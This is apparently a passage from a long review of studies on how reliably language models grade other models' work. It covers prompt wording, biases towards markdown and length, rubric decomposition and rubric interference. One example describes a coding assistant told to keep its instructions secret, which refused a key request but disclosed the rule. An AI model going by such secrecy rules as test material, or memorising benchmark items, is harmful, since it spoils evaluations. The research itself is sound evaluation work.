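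Lail and Markham added one sentence to the standard prompt, which lists general qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity. They wrote a different sentence for each of the benchmark's five categories, giving a criterion for that category. The maths sentence told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. They finalised the sentences before collecting any data, so they could not adjust them to the results.

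With one call per response, the added criterion raised GPT-5.4 from 71.7% to 74.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72.3% to 74.1%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 13.5 points, but that figure compares Claude Haiku 4.5, with the criterion and eight averaged scores per response, to a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6. With eight scores, Haiku reached 84.8% on the original prompt and 85.8% with the criterion, so the criterion accounts for one point of the 13.5.

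Even the smaller gain may not mean that the judge corrected its mistakes. For GPT-5.4, ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 17.4%, and accuracy rose by the same 3 percentage points. If those figures cover every tie that counted as an error, the judge preferred a worse response on 7.9% of questions both before and after the change. The criterion helped the judge separate responses it had rated equally, but choosing at random between those responses would have produced up to half of the gain. Lail and Markham describe their successful methods as noise control rather than new judgement.

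The maths sentence also affected models differently, which the averages don't show. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the 183 maths questions by 12.0 points, from 61.2% to 73.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 75.3% to 68.1%. With eight averaged scores, Claude's drop was larger, from 89.0% to 75.3%. Nothing in the sentence looks harmful, and the margins of error of 6 or 7 points either way are too small to explain a fall of almost 14. Someone who tested the sentence only on GPT-5.4 would have had good reason to recommend it to everyone, including people using Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose results it would have made worse.

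Lail and Markham got a smaller gain from showing the judge another question with a response and its score. With one call, this added between 1 and 2 points, and an example from a different category worked about as well as one from the same category. With eight averaged scores, it added nothing measurable. GPT-5.4 itself had scored the example, so the example could make the judge's scoring more consistent but gave it no information about how humans score. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three worked examples, which demonstrated the task more fully and produced a larger change.

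Two features of the test limit how far these results extend. Choosing the right sentence for the judge requires knowing each question's category, which is often unavailable outside a benchmark. Lail and Markham also switched off the models' hidden reasoning, and acknowledge that reasoning alone might produce some of the same improvement.

### Reasoning, and what a second call adds

For *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik compared a bare prompt with eight alternatives in the spring of 2025, using five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. Only two of the main alternatives change nothing but the prompt. In the rubric prompt, he asks the judge for a score from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, followed by a separate verdict. In the reasoning prompt, he asks for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

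Unlike rewording the prompt, swapping the order of the answers requires a second call to the judge. If the two verdicts conflict, Soumik's program records a tie. The combined strategy puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and runs it in both orders. The table shows percentage agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, with a tie as a third possible verdict.

| Judge | Bare prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Order swap (two calls) | Combined (two calls) |
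|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 |

The rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Reasoning alone clearly helped one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which gained 7.3 points. With the combined strategy, Claude gained 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5. No strategy produced a significant gain for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 400 comparisons, the study could not detect differences smaller than about 4 or 5 points, so those two may still have benefited slightly.

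How often the judges called a tie also changed. People had called 97 of the 400 comparisons ties. Claude called 98 with the bare prompt but had the lowest agreement of the five judges, so many of its ties must have been on pairs for which people had picked a winner. When it reasoned first, it called only 14 ties, so much of its gain probably came from naming a winner in pairs it had previously called ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 17 ties with the bare prompt to 65 with the combined strategy, because conflicting verdicts became ties.

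The effect of that tie rule reverses on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. No pair is a true tie, so every tie is an error. The order swap lowered the accuracy of all five judges, by 11.1 points for GPT-4o. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% and did not lower any judge's accuracy. The rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%.

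The best result on MT-Bench, 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, corresponds to a kappa of 0.549. The remaining 29% is not necessarily all error, because the human experts in the study by Zheng and colleagues agreed with each other on only 63% of votes, with ties counted in the same way. A judge can exceed that figure by staying close to the majority view. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better than all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, whose kappa never passed 0.51, although the samples and prompts differed and 71.0% is the highest of many results. With good instructions and a second call, a cheap model came close to the limit of what MT-Bench can measure, so the benchmark can't show whether a better prompt would improve it further.

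The paper contradicts itself on two points. Three gains remain significant after correcting for 20 comparisons according to the abstract, but only two according to a later passage. The disputed one is Claude's gain from reasoning, which is significant after this correction under the paper's regression (p = 0.0009) but not under its simpler paired test (p = 0.004). The paper also lists as a main claim that every judge prefers the shorter answer when the longer one is padded, but in its data three of the five judges prefer the longer one.

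### The same request in other words

Prompts that give a judge different instructions also differ in wording. If wording can change a judge's verdicts even when the request stays the same, some of the apparent effect of a better rubric may come from its phrasing.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, presenting each item under two instructions that were meant to ask for the same thing. In one task, for example, the judge answered yes or no to whether a statement was "factually correct" under one instruction and "accurate" under the other. The other tasks were rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses.

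Like Lukassen and colleagues, Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated each prompt unchanged and subtracted the ordinary disagreement. The algebra shows what this measures. Suppose a judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. Verdicts from the two wordings match with probability Σ p_k q_k. Repeated verdicts match with probability Σ p_k² under the first wording and Σ q_k² under the second. Taking the average of the two repeat rates and subtracting the match between wordings leaves

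cost of rewording = ½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

If a judge always answers yes under one wording and 80% of the time under the other, the change in wording lowers agreement by ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04. That is only 4 lost agreements in 100 for a 20-point shift in how often the judge says yes, so the measure can hide a real effect in a judge that is already unsteady. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about a judge on any task where it repeated itself less than 90% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5 agreements in 100 on coherence, but it gave the same rating to the identical prompt just 67% of the time, so the small loss doesn't show that its ratings are stable.

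Among the results that met this standard, rewording the instructions reduced the number of agreements by an average of 18.1 in 100 on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on preference between responses and 3.4 on relevance. Models from the same company tend to share quirks. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a reduction of more than 2 in 100, the smallest they considered important in practice, only for coherence and factual accuracy.

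Coherence suffers mainly because it is rated on a five-point scale, which gives ratings more ways to change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4. Most changes on the full scale were by a single point. A yes-or-no question can understate the effect, because a judge's confidence in its answer can fall sharply without the answer changing.

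The judges differed widely in stability. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6 agreements in 100, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18 and the much older Llama 3 8B lost 33. Size did not predict stability among three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Newer models were not always more stable either, since Llama 4 Scout did about as badly as Llama 3 8B. The sample included no OpenAI models.

Stability also depended on the software around the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its rating on 99.8% of identical prompts when it received the coherence items directly, but on only 68.4% when it received them in batches of fifty through an agent program. A prompt that gives consistent ratings in a direct test may give less consistent ones in the system where a team plans to use it.

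This version of JudgeSense replaces an earlier one that Bellibatlu withdrew after review. The earlier version put the correct answer first in every pair, so its finding that most judges always answered "A" could reflect either bias or accuracy. *Judging the Judges* cites that finding. One of the earlier version's templates also reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made correct judges look inconsistent. The new version fixes both faults, but nobody has independently checked that the instructions in each pair ask for the same judgement. If some don't, part of the measured inconsistency comes from judges reasonably answering different questions.

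Two wordings of a prompt can lead to different verdicts on many items and still have the same average accuracy, because the errors that one wording avoids may balance the errors it introduces. Still, Lail and Markham found their gains of 1.8 and 3.0 points using a single wording of each criterion. Testing several paraphrases of both the old and new prompts would show how much of a gain came from the criterion rather than its wording.

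### Accuracy and bias can move separately

A new prompt can raise a judge's average accuracy without changing a particular bias. It can also remove the bias or replace it with another. Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring the errors in each direction, but not from a single accuracy figure.

*Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a forum post from 2024, describes a test in which Llama 2 7B classified short film reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model was right on 100% of the positive reviews and 15% of the negative ones, which suggested a bias towards positive answers. But when the meanings of the letters were swapped, it leaned towards "(B) Negative". It might instead have favoured the last option, but it still leaned towards (B), though with less confidence, when (B) was listed above (A), so the bias was towards the letter.

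They then replaced the letters with (P) for positive and (N) for negative. Accuracy was now 75% on positive reviews and 96% on negative ones. Since the dataset is evenly split, average accuracy rose from 57.5% to 85.5%. The post concludes that the change seems to have removed the bias. The model could no longer favour the label (B), but it went from calling too many reviews positive (92.5%) to calling too few positive (39.5%), when the true share was half. The new labels might carry a smaller bias of their own, or the model might find positive reviews harder to recognise. The post also recommends worked examples, shuffled options and checks against human labels, without testing any of these as a fix.

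Formatting is a more current example. Soumik showed judges 50 pairs of answers, each pair in both orders. The two answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means that the judge always chose markdown. With the bare prompt, the scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

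Some of that preference could be sensible, because headings and lists can make an answer easier to use. It was strongest for technical questions and weakest for creative writing. In maths, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time. As a check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97%. Two people are too few to set a human standard, especially since one was the author and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, the gap for the two Gemini models is too wide for that uncertainty to explain.

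When judges reasoned before giving a verdict, their preference for markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, so most of it remained. Gemini's agreement on MT-Bench did not really change. Soumik recommends removing the formatting before judging or telling judges to ignore it, but he tested neither, and the results of other warnings give little reason to rely on such an instruction.

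Reasoning had a worse effect on the judges' preference for length. Soumik used another 50 pairs, in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts, and scored the judges the same way, where a positive score means a preference for the longer answer. GPT-4o went from −0.04 with the bare prompt to +0.26 with reasoning, while its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by only 0.4 points. The preference for length may have grown because a longer text offers more to praise when the judge analyzes it step by step. It also rose in Claude, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stayed at +0.40 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

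Under the combined strategy, Claude's agreement rose by 11.5 points, the largest gain in the study, but its preferences about format and length did not weaken. Its preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers (−0.12) became a slight preference for longer ones (+0.14).

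## Splitting the judgement into rubric items

A rubric can stay in one prompt, as when Soumik asked for five criterion scores and a verdict in a single reply. Criteria decomposition instead turns each criterion into a separate question. The best judges of 2026 answer these questions about as accurately as trained people. The combined score can still be worse than one overall judgement, because somebody has to choose, word and weight the questions.

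### The case for smaller questions

A single score does not show what is wrong with an answer. A research report that gets 7 out of 10 might contain an invented source, or it might only be dull. If the judge instead checks separately whether every claim has a citation and whether the dates are right, a developer can see which fault to fix, and a person can check each verdict against the text. Narrow questions also make irrelevant features less likely to affect the verdict. A cheerful tone can easily affect a judge's view of overall quality, but it has little bearing on whether an answer gives the correct dose of a drug.

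For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, clinicians wrote a separate list of rubric items for each conversation. The judge decides whether the last response meets each item.

Bowkis and colleagues set the condition that the pieces of a split judgement be easier to judge. This is not quite enough, because the result also depends on whether the errors on the pieces cancel out.

### How errors on items add up

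Suppose a rubric has ten yes/no items, and the judge gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If a response has to meet every item to pass, a perfect response will therefore fail about two times in three.

The total number of items met is more accurate, because a wrong "yes" can cancel a wrong "no". Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical random error, is

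√(10 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.95 points

With 40 items, the random error is 1.9 points out of 40, so it falls from 9.5% of the scale to 4.7%. Even independent errors at a fixed 10% rate pull the scores closer together. With ten items, a response that meets T of them gets 0.9T + 0.1(10 − T) points on average, or 1 + 0.8T. A response that meets nine items averages 8.2 and one that meets three averages 3.4, so a true gap of 6 points shrinks to 4.8.

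Adding items does not cancel leniency, however. Suppose a judge accepts every item that a response meets, and also 20% of the items it doesn't meet. A response that meets five of ten items then scores 6 on average, and one that meets 20 of 40 scores 24. Both averages are too high by 10% of the scale. Leniency also favours weak responses, since a response that meets two of ten items gains 1.6 points on average, while one that meets eight gains only 0.4.

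Errors may also go together. A fluent style could make a judge generous on every item of the same response. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of a total over n items, each with error rate p, becomes

√(n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

With p at 10% and ρ at 0.2, ten items give a random error of 1.6 points, or 16% of the scale. Using 40 items reduces the error only to 14% of the scale.

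### A direct test of simple and complex methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to grade with a rubric. It used five models as judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The texts came from four benchmarks, and experts had already graded all of them. PERSUADE supplied 235 school essays, scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench supplied 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 for how far the model complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 points to check. TwistDNA has records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, scored from 0 to 6.

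The simplest method gives the judge the experts' own rubric and asks for a score in one call. In criteria decomposition, OpenAI's o4-mini turned that rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria. The judge scored each part, and a program weighted the scores and combined them. The list-of-items method suits rubrics made up of separate points. The judge checks one point per call and answers 0 or 1, and a program adds up the answers. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail, with an expert persona, decision rules and worked examples. Another method uses DSPy, a program that searches for the wording and examples that give the smallest error on a practice set.

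Dev and colleagues measured the normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale. An error of 0.10 on HarmBench means the judge's score differed from the experts' by an average of 0.3 points out of 3. The table gives the lowest and highest error among the five models, and a dash means Dev and colleagues did not use the method on that benchmark.

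| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rubric, one call | 0.119–0.136 | 0.098–0.146 | 0.120–0.263 | 0.038–0.105 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136–0.180 | 0.196–0.387 | – | – |
| List of items | – | – | 0.136–0.155 | 0.076–0.131 |
| Metaprompting | 0.125–0.152 | 0.436–0.524 | 0.129–0.258 | 0.045–0.214 |
| DSPy | 0.137–0.333 | 0.116–0.469 | 0.122–0.283 | 0.188–0.198 |

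Decomposition did worst on HarmBench, where it raised every model's error by at least 70%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.133 to 0.387. The significance tests compare each method only with a weaker judge, but the 95% confidence intervals for decomposition and the simple method do not overlap for any model. On the essays, decomposition made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's error (0.134 against 0.136) and raised the error of the other four models by 0.014 to 0.044.

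Item-by-item grading had mixed results. On BioTAQ it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and slightly lowered the error of both mini models. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144 and GPT-4o's from 0.131 to 0.146, though with only 48 answers those changes could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria in one prompt, while larger ones can. They also found that the item-by-item error fell as the lists got longer, which fits this explanation, but very few questions had long lists. On TwistDNA, the method raised the error of all five models.

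How the experts graded may explain part of this pattern. BioTAQ's rubric gives one point for each listed element, so adding up separate verdicts repeats what the biologists did, whereas the essay graders gave one holistic score. HarmBench's rubric has conditions that disqualify a response. For example, if the request was for code, a response without code does not count, however detailed it is. A weighted sum cannot easily express such a rule. With nine equally weighted parts, a response that fails only the decisive one still gets eight ninths of the marks when it should get none.

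Dev and colleagues blame their practice data. Expert grades were scarce, so GPT-4.1 wrote artificial responses aimed at particular scores, and the program kept those to which o4-mini gave the intended score. A human expert then reviewed them. The weights for the essay criteria came from 85 such samples. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the chosen structure of two criteria with three subcriteria each had an error of 0.090 on artificial essays and 0.142 on real ones. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rose from 0.110 to 0.180. This gap could arise because the weights fit the artificial essays too closely or because real essays are harder to grade. Testing the simple method on the artificial essays would help to distinguish these explanations.

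Some of the worst results look more like broken prompts than poor judgement. With DSPy on TwistDNA, four models had the same error of 0.188, and their test statistics match to four decimal places. That would happen if all four gave every record the same score. With metaprompting on HarmBench, four models had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. These results are a good reason to test an automatically written prompt before using it, but they are weak evidence of how a carefully checked one would perform.

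The judge models are also old, and four of the five came from OpenAI. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost and because many do not allow a temperature of zero. A current judge might handle the decomposed rubrics better.

The simple method's low error is evidence against the blanket claim that LLM judges are unreliable. On TwistDNA, GPT-4.1's scores differed from the expert scores by about a quarter of a point out of 6 on average. Dev and colleagues also asked three administrative assistants to grade essays and three research assistants without advanced biology training to grade BioTAQ. After adjustment for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 points lower than theirs, on a scale where 100 is the largest possible error. On BioTAQ it was 1.5 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Grading 47 essays cost about $0.19 with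 GPT-4.1 and $300 with a person. However, the human graders were not experts, and the results don't include a baseline that gives every essay the same middling score, which could do fairly well if most essays are average. Still, these results give a team with a clear expert rubric little reason to start with anything more elaborate than one call.

### Verdicts that depend on the other items

If a judge answers all the items in one call, its verdict on one item can depend on which others are in the list, as Padolsey found for clarity. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this effect rubric interference and measures it in three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

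The main test compares the verdict on an item graded alone with its verdict when graded as part of the full list. The second compares a small list with a larger one that contains it. The third changes the order of the items, and the fourth adds items from unrelated conversations. The response stays the same throughout, so an ideal judge would always give the same verdict on a given item.

On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of items whether it judged them alone or in a list. The lists in the sample averaged 11.5 items before they were capped at ten. All its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Random variation cannot explain the changes, because every model agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when it repeated an evaluation. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, about 30% of conversations would have no changes. This is close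 to the observed 36%, so the changes seem to be spread widely rather than confined to a few difficult cases.

The problem was worse on finer scales. On ResearchQA, where judges score scientific answers from 0 to 4 on each item, Qwen3-32B's average change in score grew from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. When the order of the items changed, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores for only 26% of answers. When irrelevant items were added, Qwen3-32B kept all its scores for only 20%. Larger size did not help here, as the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with its own separate verdicts less often than the 8-billion-parameter model did (72.0% against 77.4%).

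In one case, Qwen3-14B scored the same answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics differently when the prompt included more criteria. When it graded factuality alone, it wrote that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation, and gave 3 out of 5. With two other criteria in the prompt, it wrote that the answer provided no factual evidence at all and gave factuality a 2. The same change raised its comprehension score from 3 to 4.

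The proposed remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment, changes the model's weights without using human labels. The judge first grades a full list of rubric items, and a program cuts its written analysis into one segment per item. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes each segment with only the relevant item in its prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards those of the copy, so the judge learns to analyse each item as if the others were absent. A second term in the training objective preserves the format of the reply.

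After training, the share of ResearchQA answers on which all of Qwen3-8B's scores matched rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-14B, trained only on ResearchQA, also became more consistent on a different dataset, FLASK, where agreement rose from 72.2% to 82.0%. In ten sample answers, attention from the model's analysis of one item to its analyses of the others fell by 64%. However, Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench.

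Greater consistency did not always bring greater accuracy. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses GPT-4.1's verdicts as a reference. When the models graded full lists, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 from 72.6% to 75.5% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 77.3% to 73.1%. Before training, both small models had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they graded the full list than when they graded each item alone. The paper acknowledges that related items may sometimes give a judge useful context. However, GPT-4.1 is itself a language model, so human labels would be needed to settle which verdicts were better.

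Interference comes from grading rubric items together, so asking about each item separately avoids it. This takes more calls, and the separate verdicts may still be wrong.

### Verdicts that the rubric text predicts

A verdict should depend on the response as well as the rubric item. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested whether it does in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They had Qwen2.5-7B judge answers from four models on HealthBench, then trained a small text classifier to predict its verdicts from the wording of the items, without the conversation or the response.

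The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Always guessing the more common verdict would give 50%. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in items that the judge marked "not met". The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the reported precision, recall and balanced accuracy are inconsistent for a single two-way classification.

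Item wording would help to predict even a perfect judge's verdicts, because some items are harder to meet than others. Most answers will be polite, for example, but few will name a specific second-line drug with its starting dose. Predictability alone therefore doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses. Training the same classifier on human verdicts would show how much of the pattern comes from item difficulty.

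Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests that control better for difficulty. In the first, Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to meet an item and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. A judge that tossed a fair coin for each response would get 25% right and 25% reversed. In the second test, they kept the response and reversed the meaning of the item. The verdict changed as intended for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's.

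The second result, that the judge marked 82.4% of Gemma's responses as failing both versions of the item, is harder to interpret because that verdict can be correct. A response that never mentions dosage fails both an item that rewards recommending a high dose and one that rewards warning against it. A small model wrote the altered texts, and the researchers checked them by hand, but only qualitatively. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and old. These tests are good evidence that it barely checks some responses against the rubric, but weak evidence about the large models that most careful evaluators would now choose.

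### Overall verdicts that do not follow from the criteria

With some rubrics, the judge scores each criterion and then forms its own overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) checked whether the overall verdict followed from the criterion scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale.

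For each judge, Feuer and colleagues fitted a formula of the form

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + error

Such a formula would leave 0% of the variance unexplained if it predicted every verdict exactly, and 100% if it did no better than always predicting the average. Adding squares and products of the scores explained at most 4 percentage points more. The best version left 26% unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning. For the DeepSeek model without reasoning, the unexplained share was about 90%.

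A large unexplained share is a problem for anyone who presents the criterion scores as the reasons for a verdict, but it does not prove that the verdicts are noise. The prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count for each question. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in creative writing would therefore be following instructions, but a single set of weights for all questions would describe it poorly. The program also recorded a tie whenever it could not extract a score, which would weaken the relationship between the scores and the verdicts.

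Feuer and colleagues found that the judges' scores on different criteria were hard to tell apart, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs. This could happen because a judge forms one general impression and repeats it for all five criteria, or because strong models really are better than weak ones at most things. When the judges scored the criteria one at a time, the raw scores changed considerably but the order of the models stayed the same. These faults may therefore matter little to people who only need a ranking, but they could badly mislead anyone who wants to know why a model lost.

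The published leaderboard hides this by converting the verdicts into ratings like those of chess players. After the conversion, the criteria explain 99.8% of the differences. Feuer and colleagues say the conversion masks the uncertainty. But averaging over hundreds of questions would also remove much of the random variation, so part of the apparent order may be real.

A program that computes the total from the item verdicts, using a formula fixed in advance, removes the gap between the criteria and the final verdict. This makes the quality of the items and their weights more important.

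### How accurately strong judges answer single items

The studies of interference, rubric wording and overall verdicts all used weak or older judges. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models, including several of the strongest from the first half of 2026. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases. In each case, the judge decides whether a piece of work by an AI system meets one rubric item. The work is either a research report, which averages about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), or a record of a coding agent's actions, which averages 49,400.

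Two groups of trained annotators independently labelled every case. They agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Measured against the final labels, the annotators had an average balanced accuracy of 94.5% on the research reports and 90.5% on the coding records. The best model in each domain was about as accurate, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 94.7% on the reports and GPT-5.4 scoring 89.4% on the coding records. The comparison probably overstates human accuracy, since the annotators' own labels became the final ones wherever they agreed.

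Nine models scored above 90% on the research reports, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6%, barely better than guessing. Findings about judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters may therefore not apply to the best current ones.

Small error rates add up over a long list of rubric items. If errors are independent and each verdict on a coding record has an 89.4% chance of being right, a judge gets all ten out of ten right only 33% of the time. At 94.7%, it does so 58% of the time. Peng and colleagues also found that errors tended to go in one direction. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was often too strict and treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. GPT-5.4 was permissive on the research reports too, so correcting for its strictness on coding records could make its totals on the reports less accurate.

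A typical error is to accept a partial match. In a case that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real one, a coding assistant had secret instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The rubric item was whether the assistant had avoided revealing its instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, although it had disclosed the rule.

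The three strong models rarely made the same mistakes. On average, each pair shared 16% of their errors on the reports and 21% on the coding records. Most errors therefore seem to come from the particular model rather than from items that are hard for every judge. But Peng and colleagues had already removed about 6% of the source items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and judges would be most likely to fail together on those items.

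Peng and colleagues tested several changes of method with six models on a fifth of the cases. Putting several items in one call had small, mixed effects when the models judged research reports. On the coding records, every model lost accuracy, often more than 10 points, once a call contained four or five items. Interference between the items could cause this, as could the difficulty of finding evidence for several items in a very long record. Asking each question three to five times and taking the majority answer achieved most of the gain available from voting.

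The wording of the instructions also affected accuracy. Telling a model to require explicit and complete satisfaction of the item raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the coding records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Kimi was the strongest of the six models on these records, which does not fit Peng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The sample had only about 170 coding cases, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

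### Choosing, wording and weighting the items

RuVerBench shows how well strong judges perform on items that people have already checked. It excludes items that called for a subjective preference, lacked a fixed reference or combined several conditions. For instance, a requirement to include the "most up-to-date" information has no definite answer unless somebody specifies a date. In everyday use, the person or model that writes the rubric has to find and repair such items.

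Well-chosen rubric items can help a lot. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a short rubric for each pair of answers. They started with pairs whose preferred answer was known. A large Qwen model analysed both answers, quoting the passages that supported each point, and then wrote the criteria that best explained the preference. The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge using it chose the preferred answer. They trained the rubric writer on 3,000 examples made this way.

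With these rubrics, a Qwen3-8B judge with no extra training averaged 85.8% on three preference benchmarks. Training the judge as well raised this to 87.0%. The best earlier rubric-based model with results on all three, which had 32 billion parameters, averaged 83.5%. The gain was larger on the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a plain good answer with a more elaborate bad one. The judge without extra training scored 81.1% there, and R3-Qwen3-8B, an earlier rubric-based model of the same size, scored 71.9%. This is some of the best evidence that well-chosen criteria can stop a judge from rewarding style.

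The main results compare the system with other models rather than with the same Qwen judge working without a rubric, so they don't isolate the effect of the rubrics. The rubric writer also reads both answers before it chooses the criteria, so much of the judging may happen at that stage. If the rubric writer misses a factual error, none of the items will cover that error, and a judge that applies them all perfectly can still choose the wrong answer.

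Adding rubric items does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. Liu and colleagues took an existing set of rubrics, most of which had at least seven items per pair, and deleted up to three items from each. When they retrained the judge, its accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points from 95.65%, so many of the items were apparently redundant. Redundant items can also make a simple total less reliable, because if two items measure the same quality, the total counts it twice and the judge is likely to get both wrong together.

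Bad wording can introduce errors that were not in the original rubric. One of the rubrics that Dev and colleagues generated by metaprompting gives an essay 1 out of 6 if it is at the lowest level on any dimension. Another rule in that rubric gives 2 to an essay that is at the lowest level on two dimensions but better on argument, evidence and organisation. An essay at the lowest level only on vocabulary and grammar fits both rules. The rubric also requires quotations or paraphrases from a text for the top level on evidence, though the students had no source text. The error on the essays hardly changed, perhaps because few essays met those conditions or because the judges relied on their general sense of a good essay.

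Weighting is the hardest of these choices to avoid, since an unweighted total is also a choice. Suppose nine items concern presentation and one concerns whether a drug dose is safe. With equal weights, a dangerous answer can get 9 out of 10. HealthBench deals with this by giving items different point values, including negative ones for harmful behaviour. But unequal weights reduce the benefit of having many items. If the dose counts for 10 points and the others for 1 each, and the judge is wrong on each item 10% of the time, the standard deviation of the total is

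√(0.1 × 0.9 × (10² + 9 × 1²)) ≈ 3.1 points out of 19

That is 16% of the scale, compared with 9.5% when ten items count equally. Nearly all of the 16% comes from the judge's verdict about the dose, so the score is only as dependable as that verdict.

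## What repetition, panels and human labels can correct

Evaluators who cannot fix a judge through its prompt or rubric can instead ask the same judge again, add other models to form a panel, or have people label some of the items. Repetition removes random variation but leaves bias in place. A panel also removes errors that its members don't share, but current models share many. Human labels can correct a biased average, though the judge may then reduce the labelling needed to evaluate the newest models by no more than half.

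### Asking the same judge again

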